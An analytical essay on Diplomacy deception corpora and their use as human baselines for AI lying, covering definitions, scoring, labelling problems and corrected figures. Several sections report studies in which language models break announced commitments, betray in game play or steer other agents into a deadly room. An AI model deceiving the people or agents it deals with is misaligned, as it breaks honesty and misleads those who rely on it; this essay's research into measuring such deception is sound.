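# Human deception corpora from Diplomacy and other games as baselines for AI lying

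## What is compared when human and AI lying are compared?

A deception corpus is a collection of messages or conversations that records which statements were lies. In many of these collections, experimenters told some participants to lie or gave them a deceptive role. A few come from games in which players chose when to lie and marked each message they sent as truthful or deceptive, while recipients marked which messages they believed. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best known of these, which comes from the board game Diplomacy. These game corpora show how often people lie when a game gives them a reason to, and how often recipients notice. Researchers use them as a baseline for judging whether an AI system lies more or less than people do.

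Reports of AI lying often lack a human baseline. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six short games and found that the models lied in 56.6% of scenarios. In the fishing game, each player catches between zero and five fish, and the lake collapses if the total exceeds three fish per player. The researchers gave the model these rules, the catch it had supposedly announced in public, and the other players' announcements, then told it to choose its real catch to maximise its payout. They counted any departure from the announcement as a lie. But they had written the announcements themselves, and no people played the same scenarios, so we can't tell from this figure whether people would have kept to announcements written for them any more often than the models did.

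The headline rate also depends on the choice of games. When a model could gain from a departure without hurting the group, it made such a departure 72.9% of the time on average. When it could gain only by hurting the group, the rate was 38.4%. Different instructions would also have changed the headline rate. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game declared they would do next with what they then did. The agents departed from 44% of their declarations without permission to lie, and from 65% with it.

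Diplomacy players marked about 5% of their messages as lies. That is a share of all messages, including greetings and small talk, while the models' 56.6% is the share of scenarios in which a model broke an announcement, and every scenario contained an announcement to break. The two figures therefore don't show that the models are eleven times as dishonest as the players.

### The rules of Diplomacy

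Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres. A power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and it wins by controlling 18. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the current official rulebook, the draw for countries is the only element of chance.

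Each turn of Diplomacy begins with negotiation, which lasts half an hour on the first turn and 15 minutes on later ones. Players talk privately in twos and threes and may say anything. Their agreements aren't binding, even in writing. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at once. While writing orders, players can rely only on what the others have said they will do.

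Diplomacy players need allies because of how combat works. All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so a lone army attacking another lone army fails. For the attack to succeed, a second unit must give up its own move to add its strength, which the game calls support. *Introduction to Diplomacy* (Calhamer, 1975) gives the example of an army moving from Brest to Picardy with support from a fleet in the English Channel. The attack has a strength of two, so it dislodges a single defender. The supporting unit can belong to another player, and often must, because each player starts with only three or four units.

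Alliances break because only one power can reach 18 centres (though the survivors may also agree to share a draw). A betrayal, or "stab", depends on surprise, so the victim must have come to trust the betrayer. Calhamer advises players to stab only with enough force to prevent retaliation, and never for a single unit. He also holds that players do better with alliances than without them, even though alliances are unenforceable, because there is some chance that the other side will keep them. On this account, good play involves a great deal of honest cooperation and an occasional well-placed lie. The game's incentives, and not just the players' scruples, therefore help explain a low lie rate in Diplomacy.

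### Errors, lies, deception and broken commitments

What a Diplomacy player says can fail to match the truth in four ways, and studies of lying differ in which of these they count.

A player can say something false by mistake. Rome and Venice share a land border but no coastline, so a fleet cannot move directly from one to the other. A beginner playing Italy who doesn't know this may sincerely assure Austria that his fleet in Rome will be in Venice next turn.

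The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it to be true. In an example from the Diplomacy rulebook, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia and then orders it to stay, which blocks the German army ordered into Prussia and the fleet ordered into Berlin behind it. A lie doesn't have to be false under this definition. If Russia invents a Turkish plan to attack Austria, and Turkey turns out to have that plan, Russia has still lied.

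Deception is broader than lying. It means causing or trying to cause a false belief, by a false statement or by other means, though on a stricter philosophical usage only successful attempts count. For example, Germany might ask France whether the French army in Burgundy will attack Munich, next door. France replies that he is worried about the English fleet in the Channel, which is true, and then attacks Munich. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares human players with Cicero, Meta's 2022 AI that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English. It notes that some top players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue.

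A speaker breaks a commitment by not carrying out a stated action, whatever the speaker intended when stating it. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the example of Germany agreeing with England to move a fleet to Sweden and then attacking England in Norway. In their formal test, a commitment is broken whenever *a* ∉ *A*, where *a* is the action one player promised another and *A* is the set of orders the promising player finally submits. Computers cannot check intention, so the test is attractive because it requires checking only the orders.

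Broken commitments are an imperfect measure of lying. Germany may have agreed with England to move to Sweden and meant to do so, then noticed a French threat and moved to Denmark without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues still count this as deception, because England went on relying on the agreement. Germany may also have written the wrong order by mistake, which the rules oblige him to follow if it is legal, though a player can falsely claim such a mistake to hide a deliberate betrayal. Many other lies break no commitment, because they concern what a third player said or intends. Calhamer also describes players who make conflicting agreements with everyone before the first move and decide which to keep only while writing their orders. Such a player knows that he will break some of his promises but not yet which ones, and I doubt that any definition classifies him neatly.

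Under these distinctions, Shi and colleagues measured broken commitments, though unusual ones, because the models had not made the commitments themselves. A second model graded their written reasoning and found that most of the departures came with little or no sign of awareness that a promise was at stake, but this check would miss any reasoning the models did not write down. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which had language models play the board game itself, reports "betrayal rates" that divide broken promises by total promises, and it counts a failure to act as a breach. These rates therefore have a different denominator from figures given as a share of messages, even when both come from Diplomacy.

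*Four Bridges* (2026) instead measures how often an agent behaves deceptively in a game where it knows which room is deadly and the others do not. The informed agent did so in 6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra and in 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. But Claude Opus 5 mostly proposed the deadly room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 mostly kept silent or endorsed a plan that put someone there. Silence is not a statement, and under the strict definition neither is a bare proposal, so a model can score 100% for deception without lying.

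An older objection to calling any of this lying comes from the philosopher Thomas Carson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. He imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits and expect the same in return, and argues that they do not lie, because neither vouches for the truth of what he says. Diplomacy players also know that the rules allow falsehood, but the parallel is weak, because a betrayal depends on the victim's belief, the betrayer speaks to produce that belief, and receivers do take most messages as true, a tendency known as truth bias. The betrayer's false messages therefore meet the traditional definition of lying. The permission in the rules matters for blame and for how far a player's conduct in the game can be generalised to his conduct elsewhere.

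### Four outcomes and how to score them

When both the sender and the receiver label a message, there are four possible outcomes. Peskov and colleagues call a truthful message "Straightforward" if the receiver believes it and "Cassandra" if the receiver takes it for a lie, after the prophetess whom nobody believed. A lie is "Deceived" if the receiver believes it and "Caught" if not. A sender-labelled lie is a message that its writer marked as intended to deceive, and a suspected lie is one that its receiver marked as a lie, rightly or wrongly.

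The labels can be wrong in small ways. In one game, Germany excused a silence by saying he had been away doing German things, perhaps brewing lagers. Italy marked the joke as a lie because it was literally untrue, then wrote to explain that he didn't think Germany had meant to deceive. The labels still class the message as a Cassandra, although neither player distrusted the other.

An invented set of 1,000 messages, 50 of them lies, shows how the scoring works. The share of lies before anyone tries to detect them is the base rate, here 5%. Suppose the receivers suspect 40 messages and are right about 10 of them:

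| | Receiver suspects a lie | Receiver believes the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender is lying | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sender is truthful | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

- Accuracy is the share of all messages that the receivers judge correctly: (10 + 920) / 1,000 = 93%.
- Precision is the share of suspected messages that really are lies: 10 / 40 = 25%.
- Recall is the share of lies that the receivers suspect: 10 / 50 = 20%.
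- The false positive rate is the share of truthful messages that they wrongly suspect: 30 / 950, or about 3.2%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 22%.

A receiver who never suspects a lie is right about all 950 truthful messages and wrong about all 50 lies. His accuracy is 95%, higher than that of the receivers who caught ten liars, but his recall is zero and his F1 is zero by convention. A receiver who suspects every message has perfect recall but only 5% precision, so his F1 is about 10%. Because F1 penalises both strategies, Peskov and colleagues prefer it to accuracy for scoring human players and detection programs.

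Precision also depends on the base rate of lies, even if the receivers' habits stay the same. If 500 of 1,000 messages were lies, with recall at 20% and the false positive rate at 3.2% as before, these receivers would suspect 100 lies and about 16 truths. Their precision would rise from 25% to 86%, although they would be no better at telling lies from truths. Comparing how well people detect human and AI lies therefore requires first checking that the lies were about equally common.

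### Lying often and lying well

A human baseline can be used to compare how often humans and AIs lie, or how often their lies are believed. Lie frequency is the number of lies over a stated denominator, which is 50 in 1,000 messages in the invented set. Lie success is the share of lies that the receiver believes, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%, in the same set. It equals one minus the receivers' recall in detecting lies.

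An AI can lie less often than people do and still have a higher success rate when it lies. For example, an AI player might send 1,000 messages to similar receivers, lie in 20 of them and get away with 19. It would lie less than half as often as the people do and deceive its partners fewer times in total, 19 against 40, but 95% of its lies would succeed. The lying rate is relevant to how the system is disposed to behave, while the success rate should concern anyone who relies on human listeners to catch its lies.

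Lie success also needs to be checked against how often truthful messages are suspected, because it depends on the listener as well as the liar. People who know they are dealing with a machine may distrust whatever it writes, and will then often disbelieve its truthful messages as well as its lies. In the invented set, the receivers suspected 20% of lies and 3.2% of truthful messages, so they had some ability to tell them apart. If they had suspected 20% of both, their recall (the share of lies they suspected) would have been the same, but they would have shown no ability to tell lies from truthful messages.

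Measuring how often senders deceive requires knowing what they meant, and measuring whether they succeed also requires knowing what the receiver believed. The experiment by Shi and colleagues had no receiver, since each scenario involved a single model and a written summary of what the others had announced. The result of a game is a poor substitute for a record of the receiver's belief. In *Four Bridges*, at least one uninformed agent walked into the deadly room in 94% of runs. Unless the informed agent disclosed what it knew, the rate was about the same whether it had behaved deceptively or honestly.

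## How were Diplomacy players brought to label their own lies?

Online Diplomacy leaves a log of every message and order, so researchers can look for betrayals without asking the players. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) did this in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, using 249 games and about 145,000 messages from two online platforms. They inferred friendships from the players' orders. They treated supporting another player's unit as friendly, and invading that player's territory or supporting their enemy as hostile. They ignored ambiguous cases, such as two units colliding in an empty province, because allies sometimes arrange this to keep it empty.

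This study counted two players as friends if they made at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support over at least three seasons, with no gap longer than five seasons. A season is one turn, and each game year has a spring and a fall. The friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, and the betrayer was whoever attacked first. Logs are good for measuring how long alliances last. For example, a friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more.

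Niculae and colleagues then matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never broke down. They compared the messages from the period when both players still seemed friendly. Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships and used fewer planning words than their victims did. A program trained on such cues could tell seasons of friendships that ended in betrayal from seasons of lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% by chance. The victims were never asked whether they suspected anything. Niculae and colleagues put their performance at chance because they kept supporting their betrayers, but a player may doubt an ally and still decide to help him.

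Niculae and colleagues also infer the betrayers' intentions. In one exchange, Germany offers to support Austria's armies if they move east. Austria calls it a perfect plan, says he is happy to follow through, thanks his "Bruder", and promptly invades Germany. Niculae and colleagues read this as a well-concealed plan, but Austria may have changed his mind after writing, so we can't tell whether his message was a lie. Other researchers can't settle such cases from the public data either. The *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) covers 250 betrayals and 250 matched friendships. It gives word counts, politeness scores and word lists for each message but leaves out the text to protect the players' privacy.

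### A bot that held each message until its writer labelled it

Peskov and colleagues had players label their own messages as they wrote them. The players entered orders on Backstabbr, a website that runs Diplomacy games, and talked on Discord, a chat platform popular with online Diplomacy players. They could not message each other directly, so they wrote to a bot, which passed on each message only after the sender had marked it as truthful or deceptive. The receiver then marked whether they thought it was the truth or a lie. The bot also copied the state of the board from Backstabbr, so each message is linked to the position in the game when it was written.

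The players used a definition of lying that Peskov and colleagues took from a 1966 article by Frederick Siegler, in which people who lie typically "say what [they] know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener". Veteran players helped choose the definition so that it would fit how people play Diplomacy.

Players had to judge each message as either truth or lie. Peskov and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to call a statement a lie and would prefer degrees of deception, but they wanted the task to be as simple as possible. Twelve games with seven players each make 84 seats, and the player in each seat sent about 200 messages on average and received as many, all of which needed a judgement. Long messages often mix truth and falsehood. Players were to mark a message as a lie if any part of it was deceptive, however much of the rest was true, because the true part may serve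 as cover for the false part.

The pool ranged from beginners to top-ranked players and tournament veterans who had played over 100 games. The average player had played more than fifty games and considered himself a better liar than most. About 80% were men. Peskov and colleagues invited good players back for further games, based on how actively they took part, how they labelled and how well they played. Fewer than 84 people therefore filled the 84 seats, and the selection favoured diligent labellers who played well.

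People already play Diplomacy for free, and a game can last a month, so the pay mainly rewarded finishing. Players got at least $40 for completing a game. The winner got $24, which the survivors split if they agreed on a draw. Another $10 went to the player with the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender marked as lies and the receiver believed. Peskov (2022) adds in his dissertation, *Gathering Language Data Using Experts*, that everyone received $10 for starting and that nobody dropped out.

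### Italy and Germany fall out

The paper opens with an exchange between an expert playing Italy and someone playing his first game, as Germany. They have been allies for years of game time, but the newcomer now suspects that Italy is passing Germany's plans to England.

Italy replies that if he were lying he would smile and say "that sounds great", and that he has been honest because he sincerely thought of the two of them as partners. He marks this message as a lie, and Germany marks it as the truth. Germany then accuses Italy of failing to warn him of unexpected moves, revealing things to England without permission, and then making up a story about it. Both mark the accusation as truthful. Italy appeals to his reputation in the hobby for sincerity and says he will understand if Germany no longer wants to work with him. He marks this as a lie too. Germany attacks, Italy remarks that the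 game just got less fun, and Germany answers "For you, maybe". Both players mark both remarks as truthful.

Someone who saw only the orders would see Germany attack an ally and might well call him the betrayer. The labels show that Italy lied about being honest, which no order could have revealed. Italy admitted later in the game that he had been playing both sides.

Germany's labels are harder to interpret. He marked Italy's claim to be an honest partner as true, but in his very next message he told Italy that it wasn't. He later wrote that England had been forwarding him Italy's most incriminating messages, so he had known that Italy was giving his moves away. Germany may have been judging a different part of Italy's message. In the full transcript, the message begins "No, all thumbs up from me", which the paper's opening table leaves out. These players used "thumbs up" to mean a truthful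 label, and Italy had marked Germany's last few messages as truthful. Germany may also have clicked "truth" out of habit. Either way, a receiver's label is weaker evidence of what he believed than it first appears.

### What the released data contain

The corpus has 17,289 messages from twelve games. Peskov and colleagues used nine games to train lie-detection programs, one to tune them and two to test them. Because they kept each game whole, no program is tested on a game used to train or tune it, though some players appear in more than one game.

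Each record covers the conversation between one pair of players over a whole game. Seven players form 21 pairs, which gives 189 conversations for training, 21 for tuning and 42 for testing. These counts come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, which describes the Diplomacy corpus despite a title that refers to something else. For every message, the record gives:

- the text, the sender and the receiver
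- the sender's label and the receiver's label
- the season and year of the game
- the sender's number of supply centres, and how far he is ahead of or behind the receiver
- the position of the message in the conversation and in the game as a whole.

The University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* page has a sample record of eleven messages between Russia and Turkey. Russia greets Turkey and proposes an alliance, then agrees in another message to keep the Black Sea demilitarised. He marked both messages as deceptive, and Turkey believed both. In the last message, from the game year 1905, Russia apologises for betraying Turkey and says it's cool that they got to do the study. Turkey did not label that message. By then Russia had seven supply centres and Turkey had none, so Turkey had probably stopped playing.

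In the files, "true" marks a truthful message and "false" a deceptive one. *PU-Lie* (2025), which trains a program to detect the lies in this corpus, says that "true" means a lie. This can't be right, because nine of the eleven sender labels in the sample record are "true", including the one on Russia's apology. *PU-Lie* itself puts deceptive messages at about 4.5% of the corpus, which fits only the coding on the dataset card.

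The senders' labels are complete because the bot would not deliver a message without one. Receivers could leave a message unlabelled, and did so less than 10% of the time. For example, the paper's opening table shows Germany marking Italy's message about his reputation as the truth, but the full transcript records no label from Germany. Anyone who uses the corpus has to decide how to handle these gaps, since treating a missing label as belief counts some lies as successful without evidence that the receiver believed them.

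### Does labelling change how people play?

A player who has to declare each lie to a bot may lie less than usual, or may come to treat lying as the point of the exercise. Germany and Italy joked about the labels and appealed to them, which players in an ordinary game can't do. Germany answered one of Italy's jokes with "Marked as true". When Italy told him "You are my favorite", he replied that he had marked it as a lie, because Austria was clearly the favourite. Near the end, Italy complimented Germany's play "with the truth detector activated". Italy had also begun the conversation by calling this a low-stakes game, not a tournament, and suggesting an unusual opening for fun.

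Peskov and colleagues tried to keep play as normal as possible. They recruited people who already played, had veterans help make the interface less annoying, and tied most of the pay to finishing. While the games were running, Peskov also didn't tell the players what the team had learned about the language of lies, so that it would not influence how they wrote.

The labelling did not stop people from talking. The twelve games average about 1,440 messages each, against about 580 in the games that Niculae and colleagues collected. The higher count is only weak reassurance, because Discord encourages short messages and these players were unusually engaged. Message counts also don't measure how often the players would have lied without the labels. A better test would compare how often the same players attacked their allies in games with and without labelling, on the same platform. Peskov and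 colleagues report no such comparison, so the size of any effect on lying is unknown.

### Does the bonus invite extra lie labels?

The $10 prize gave players a reason to mark honest messages as lies. Receivers believed most of what they read, so nearly every honest message marked as a lie would count as a successful one. Peskov and colleagues say they therefore kept the prize small compared with the other payments. They also monitored the games during play and found that no player marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies.

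The 20% figure rules out a player who marked everything as a lie, but a player could still have labelled some truthful messages as lies and reached three times the average rate of about 5% without standing out. The $10 prize for the most successful lies was also not always small compared with the reward for winning. Five players shared the win in Italy and Germany's game, which comes to $4.80 each if they split the $24 equally, and Italy also took the prize for lying.

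The prize depended on the number of messages, so a long lie sent in pieces counted several times. When Germany accused Italy of feeding information to England, Italy defended himself in eight consecutive messages and marked every one as a lie, including one that said only that the accusation frustrated him. Germany marked all eight as true. Nothing suggests that Italy did this for the money, and people often break up long messages in chat. Ten dollars is also a weak incentive for a month of play, so the prize probably inflated the lie count only a little. But because the corpus counts deceptive messages rather than separate deceptions, this one speech adds eight lies to the total.

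The opposite worry is that players under-report their lies. Peskov and colleagues argue that people who play such games are more willing to revel in their deception than users of dating sites, for example, are to admit theirs. This is plausible for lies that players are proud of, but less convincing for half-truths that they have persuaded themselves are honest. Outsiders can't check the players' labels.

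### Does a choice between truth and lie hide omission?

The instructions left it unclear how to label a message that deceives without saying anything false. The definition given to players was about saying what one knows to be false, but the choice on their screens was between a truthful message and one intended to deceive, which is broader. Peskov and colleagues write that they count strategic omissions as deception. Some players seem to have thought of lying broadly too, since they mentioned evasiveness and over-qualification when asked what a lie looks like.

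Germany's messages show how the labels can miss deception. While Italy was attacking France, Germany kept asking Italy where he would strike next and urged him to coordinate. Germany later confessed that he had been collecting Italy's plans to pass them to France, yet he had marked his messages from those turns as truthful. He could defend those labels under the definition he was given, because a question is not a false statement, but he was deceiving Italy about why he asked. A player who deceives by staying silent produces no label at all, because the bot has no message to hold.

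For this reason the corpus probably understates how much players deceived each other, and its lie rate can't be compared with rates from studies with broader instructions. When Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games between people and Cicero, they let players mark broken commitments, hedging about the state of an alliance and anything else that felt deceptive.

Checking the orders would not solve the problem, because most of the lies players marked are not about moves. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) categorized these lies and found that lies about moves make up less than 1.7% of all messages, or at most about a third of the lies. Italy, for instance, told Germany that he liked him better than he liked England and marked the message as a lie, but no order could have shown that it was false.

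## How often do Diplomacy players lie, and about what?

Players in the 2020 Diplomacy corpus marked about one message in twenty as a lie, but the rate differs between parts of the corpus:

| Part of the corpus | Messages | Sender-labelled lies | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine training games | 13,132 | 591 | 4.5% |
| All twelve games | 17,289 | 842 | 4.9% |
| Analysed messages from the two test games | 2,475 | 207 | 8.4% |

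Peskov and colleagues counted the lies in the training games, and *Should I Trust You?* later counted them in all twelve games. The figure for the test games is the total from the original paper's breakdown of how receivers and the best detection program judged each lie. The 2,475 messages are probably the ones that receivers labelled, since the breakdown depends on receivers' judgements.

Over the whole corpus, this comes to an average of ten lies per player per game.

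### How much weight can the average bear?

The test games contained 207 lies in 2,475 messages. If each message had independently had a 4.5% chance of being a lie, the rate in the training games, there would have been about 111 lies, give or take 20. Chance variation between messages can't explain a gap that large, so the games themselves must differ in how much people lied.

This makes the corpus a smaller sample than it looks. Treating the 17,289 messages as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 5.2% for the overall lie rate, which is far too narrow. It is better to treat each game as the unit, but there are only twelve games, and some share players. If four of them had been like the test games instead of two, the average would have been nearer 6%. The corpus therefore supports a statement such as "experienced players label a few percent of their messages as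 lies", but not a comparison that depends on whether the human rate is 4% or 6%.

This unevenness has affected later work. *Should I Trust You?* tested its lie detector on 1,000 messages taken from the corpus without further selection, and 80 of them were lies. A random sample of that size from all twelve games would contain about 49 lies and almost never 80, so the messages may have come from a few games with many lies. *PU-Lie* gives a lie rate of 4.5% for the whole corpus, but this matches the rate in the training games alone.

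The rate also depends on the kind of message counted. *Should I Trust You?* used 344 messages in which experts had marked up the negotiations, and 59 (17%) were lies. The paper doesn't explain how the experts chose those messages, so 17% is not an estimate for all negotiation in Diplomacy. But it suggests that leaving out small talk could raise the lie rate several times over.

### Italy's game

Peskov and colleagues describe in detail the game in which Italy and Germany fell out. Players marked 8% of its messages as lies. The paper doesn't identify the test games, so this game may be one of them, and the 8% may not be independent evidence of a high rate.

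Italy first planned with Austria to defeat Turkey. He told Turkey that he had been silent early on because he had had a rough day, and promised not to attack. Turkey believed the promise, though not the lies that followed, and Italy struck first. Meanwhile, Italy offered England a long-term alliance against France, mixing one large lie with several small truths. The plan removed France as the greatest threat to Italy.

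Italy next persuaded England to betray Germany, England's long-time ally, by arguing that England would soon have nowhere left to expand. England accepted Italy's help and expected something in return. In 1906 Italy lied to England and then attacked.

By 1907 Italy was so strong that the other four surviving players joined forces against him. He wrote to all four that he was outnumbered, that the game had lost its excitement and that they should agree on a five-way draw. He marked this proposal as a lie in his conversation with Germany. The others believed he wanted a draw, and Italy went back on the offensive. The game had more lies in 1907 than in any other year, partly because the corpus counts a message once for each player who received it. If Italy marked all four copies of his proposal as lies, it added four to the total.

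Italy ended up sharing the result with the other four, so his lies did not win him the game outright. Peskov and colleagues credit his successful lies with giving him his lead in supply centres. In a summary written after the game, Italy gave much of the credit to Austria, whose loyalty left him free to attack France and who was "a little too generous" in granting him centres. In a message he marked as truthful, he complained that Russia and England had tricked him into breaking this alliance after seven years. One game can't show how much of his success came from lying and how much from having a reliable ally.

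Lying had different results elsewhere in the corpus. In one game, Russia broke two promises in a row, the other players took his excuses and apologies for lies, and he was soon eliminated. Honesty could also fail. A strong Austria made a sincere approach to a rising Germany and was eliminated. Germany had won Austria's trust with an invented story about being a Boy Scout in Maine.

### Lies per player and per relationship

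Peskov and colleagues publish no table of lies per player or per pair of players. After each game, they asked players whom they had betrayed and who had betrayed them, but they give no totals.

In the full transcript between Italy and Germany, about 50 of the 321 messages are labeled as lies, and Italy sent all of those. The first lie comes after about 130 messages, when Germany accuses Italy of betraying both his confidence and England's, and Italy replies that he had encouraged Germany and England to keep working together. From then on, Italy marked a little under half of his messages to Germany as lies.

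That conversation is one of 252 in the corpus but contains about 6% of all the lies. Over the whole conversation, Italy marked more than a quarter of his messages to Germany as lies. No player went much above 20% across a game, so he was probably more honest with the others. A player's average rate can therefore hide large differences between his relationships, and the average for one relationship can hide when one side began to lie.

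### What are the lies about?

*Should I Trust You?* sorted the lies by keyword. The program checked each lie against the lists below, from top to bottom, and put it in the first category that matched:

| Category | Keywords | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
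| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Other | none of the above | 459 |

The categories add up to 824, not 842. The later, published version of *Should I Trust You?* repeats these numbers and doesn't explain the missing 18 lies.

The sorting was meant to find lies about moves for training the detector, and it is a poor guide to what players lie about in general. More than half of the lies fall under "other", including "I can settle for survival. Deal." Italy's claim to like Germany better than England would also be counted there, because it contains neither "trust" nor "friend". The count of 28 lies feigning loyalty is therefore almost certainly too low.

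The count of deceptive moves has errors in both directions. One player wrote "Not sure what your plan is" and then claimed to be covering Marseilles, Paris and Belgium. This is a lie about his orders, but the program classed it as withheld information because "covering" is not on its list of move words. Italy once sent Germany a long reminder of everything Italy had done for him, and marked the message as a lie. The rule would class it as a deceptive move because it contains the words "attack" and "support", even though it proposes no move.

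Even if a third of the lies concern moves, honest messages may concern moves at least as often. In *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023) had annotators label sentences that senders had marked as truthful in the training games. About 25% of these sentences revealed the speaker's own plans, thoughts or goals, and about 45% dealt with what the recipient should do or was planning. These figures can't be compared directly with a keyword count of whole messages, because they are shares of sentences and were judged by people. But they show that players talk about moves a lot when they are being honest.

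Peskov and colleagues trained a simple program on the words in each message to see which ones it associated with lies and which with truths. Words that profess sincerity, such as "sincerely" and "frankly", were associated with lies, as were words the researchers link to apology. Casual forms of address such as "dude" and "man" were associated with truths, as were words for passing on information, such as "fyi". The names of contested provinces such as Budapest and Sevastopol were associated with lies, and those of more secure ones such as Berlin with truths. This fits the game's incentives, since a player has more to gain from misleading someone about a province that both of them might take. The program had only 591 lies to learn from, so the weight on any single word is uncertain.

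### From messages to conversations

If 5% of messages are lies, the share of conversations that contain a lie can be much higher. If each message has the same independent probability *p* of being a lie, a conversation of *n* messages contains at least one lie with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 30 messages at 5%, this is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. The average conversation in the corpus has about 69 messages, counting both players, which gives 97%. Under these assumptions, almost every pair of players would have at least one lie between them by the end of the game.

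But Italy's lies show that the assumptions are wrong, and clustering lowers the result. A conversation needs only one lie to count, so when many lies fall in the same conversation, fewer are left for the others. Three invented sets of 30-message conversations, all with an average lie rate of 5%, show how much this matters:

| How the lies are spread | Conversations with at least one lie |
|---|---|
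| Every conversation has a 5% lie rate | 79% |
| Half have a 9% rate and half have a 1% rate | 60% |
| One in five has a 25% rate and the rest have none | 20% |

The last row is extreme, but the conversation between Italy and Germany, at about 16%, shows that some pairs are far above the average. Runs of lies within a conversation, such as Italy's eight-message defence of himself, also add lies without adding deceived partners.

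We therefore can't infer from the per-message rate how many relationships in these games involved lying. It could be anywhere from a minority to nearly all of them. Peskov and colleagues report only the totals, but counting the labels in the released files would give the number.

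## How well do the lies players suspect match the lies they tell?

In the nine training games of the 2020 Diplomacy corpus, senders marked 591 messages as lies and receivers marked 566, but these were mostly different messages. According to Peskov and colleagues, receivers missed most of the lies, and the messages they suspected were rarely lies.

The totals don't always match either. In the game that Italy led, senders marked 8% of the messages as lies and receivers marked 3%. Even if every suspicion had been right, receivers would have missed more than half of the lies. The training totals for senders and receivers also cover slightly different numbers of messages, because receivers left some of the 13,132 messages unlabelled.

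Peskov and colleagues give an example of each of the four outcomes:

- **Straightforward (true and believed).** A player writes "Salut!", announces that his embassy is open and says the two of them could probably come to an arrangement.
- **Deceived (a lie, but believed).** A player tells another "You, sir, are a terrific ally". He adds that the other did more than he needed to, which makes the alliance feel like a long-term thing.
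- **Cassandra (true, but suspected).** A player doesn't mind whether they attack "T" or "A" first, presumably Turkey or Austria. He promises to message nobody else until the two of them have a plan, and says that the receiver is the ally he wants.
- **Caught (a lie, and suspected).** A player asks whether it is worth talking this turn. He says he "sincerely wanted to work something out" last turn but took the other's silence as a bad sign.

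The lie that the receiver believed and the truth that the receiver suspected are hard to tell apart by their wording. In both messages, the writer flatters the receiver and claims to be committed to the alliance.

### Did players spot 88.3% of lies?

Peskov and colleagues' breakdown of their two test games shows that senders told 207 lies and receivers caught 42 of them, or about 20%. This contradicts the paper's statement that humans "spot 88.3% of lies".

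The paper doesn't say how many truthful messages receivers suspected, but we can work this out from their F1 score for lies, which was 22.5%. In terms of counts, F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *F* + *M*), where *C* is the number of lies caught, *M* the number missed and *F* the number of false alarms. With 42 caught and 165 missed, 84 / (84 + *F* + 165) = 0.225, so *F* is about 124. The full table for the test games is then:

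| | Receiver suspects a lie | Receiver believes the message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender is lying | 42 | 165 | 207 |
| Sender is truthful | 124 | 2,144 | 2,268 |
| Total | 166 | 2,309 | 2,475 |

The receivers judged 42 + 2,144 = 2,186 of the 2,475 messages correctly, which is 88.3%. The paper's figure therefore appears to be accuracy over all messages, and the sentence should not have said "of lies". According to the paper's next sentence, the number sounds better than it is because lies are so rare. This supports the accuracy reading, since the rarity of lies inflates accuracy but not the share of lies that receivers catch.

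Two other published scores fit the table. The rebuilt table gives a macro F1, the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for truthful messages, of 58.1%, which matches the paper's figure for human players. The researchers also tested programs that predicted receivers' suspicions, and one that always predicted belief had a macro F1 of 48.3%. That score is possible only if receivers suspected between 159 and 167 of the messages, and the rebuilt table has 166. The table is still inferred from rounded scores, not counted from the released labels, so the number of false alarms could be off by one.

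Another version of the paper, apparently an earlier one, gives 93.9% instead of 88.3% in the same sentence, although its F1 scores for human players are identical. The 93.9% can't be accuracy in the test games, because missing 165 lies would limit accuracy to 93.3% even if the receivers had made no other mistakes. It can't be the share of lies caught either, and its source is unclear. Quoting 88.3% as the rate at which people detect lies in Diplomacy overstates that rate more than fourfold.

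### Better than chance, but less accurate than believing everything

A player who believed every message in the test games would have been right 91.6% of the time, about three percentage points more than the actual receivers, but would have caught no lies. The receivers were less accurate because three out of four of their suspicions were wrong.

Players' suspicions were still far more accurate than chance. The 166 messages they suspected included 42 lies, while 166 messages picked at random would include about 14 (166 × 207 / 2,475). Players suspected 20.3% of the lies and 5.5% of the truthful messages, so they were 3.7 times as likely to suspect a lie as a truthful message.

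The same comparison shows that the matching totals in the training games are weak evidence that receivers suspected the right messages. If receivers had suspected messages at random, about 25 of the 566 suspected messages would have been lies. If they had caught lies at the same rate as in the test games, about 120 would have been lies, and nearly four-fifths of the suspected messages would still have been truthful.

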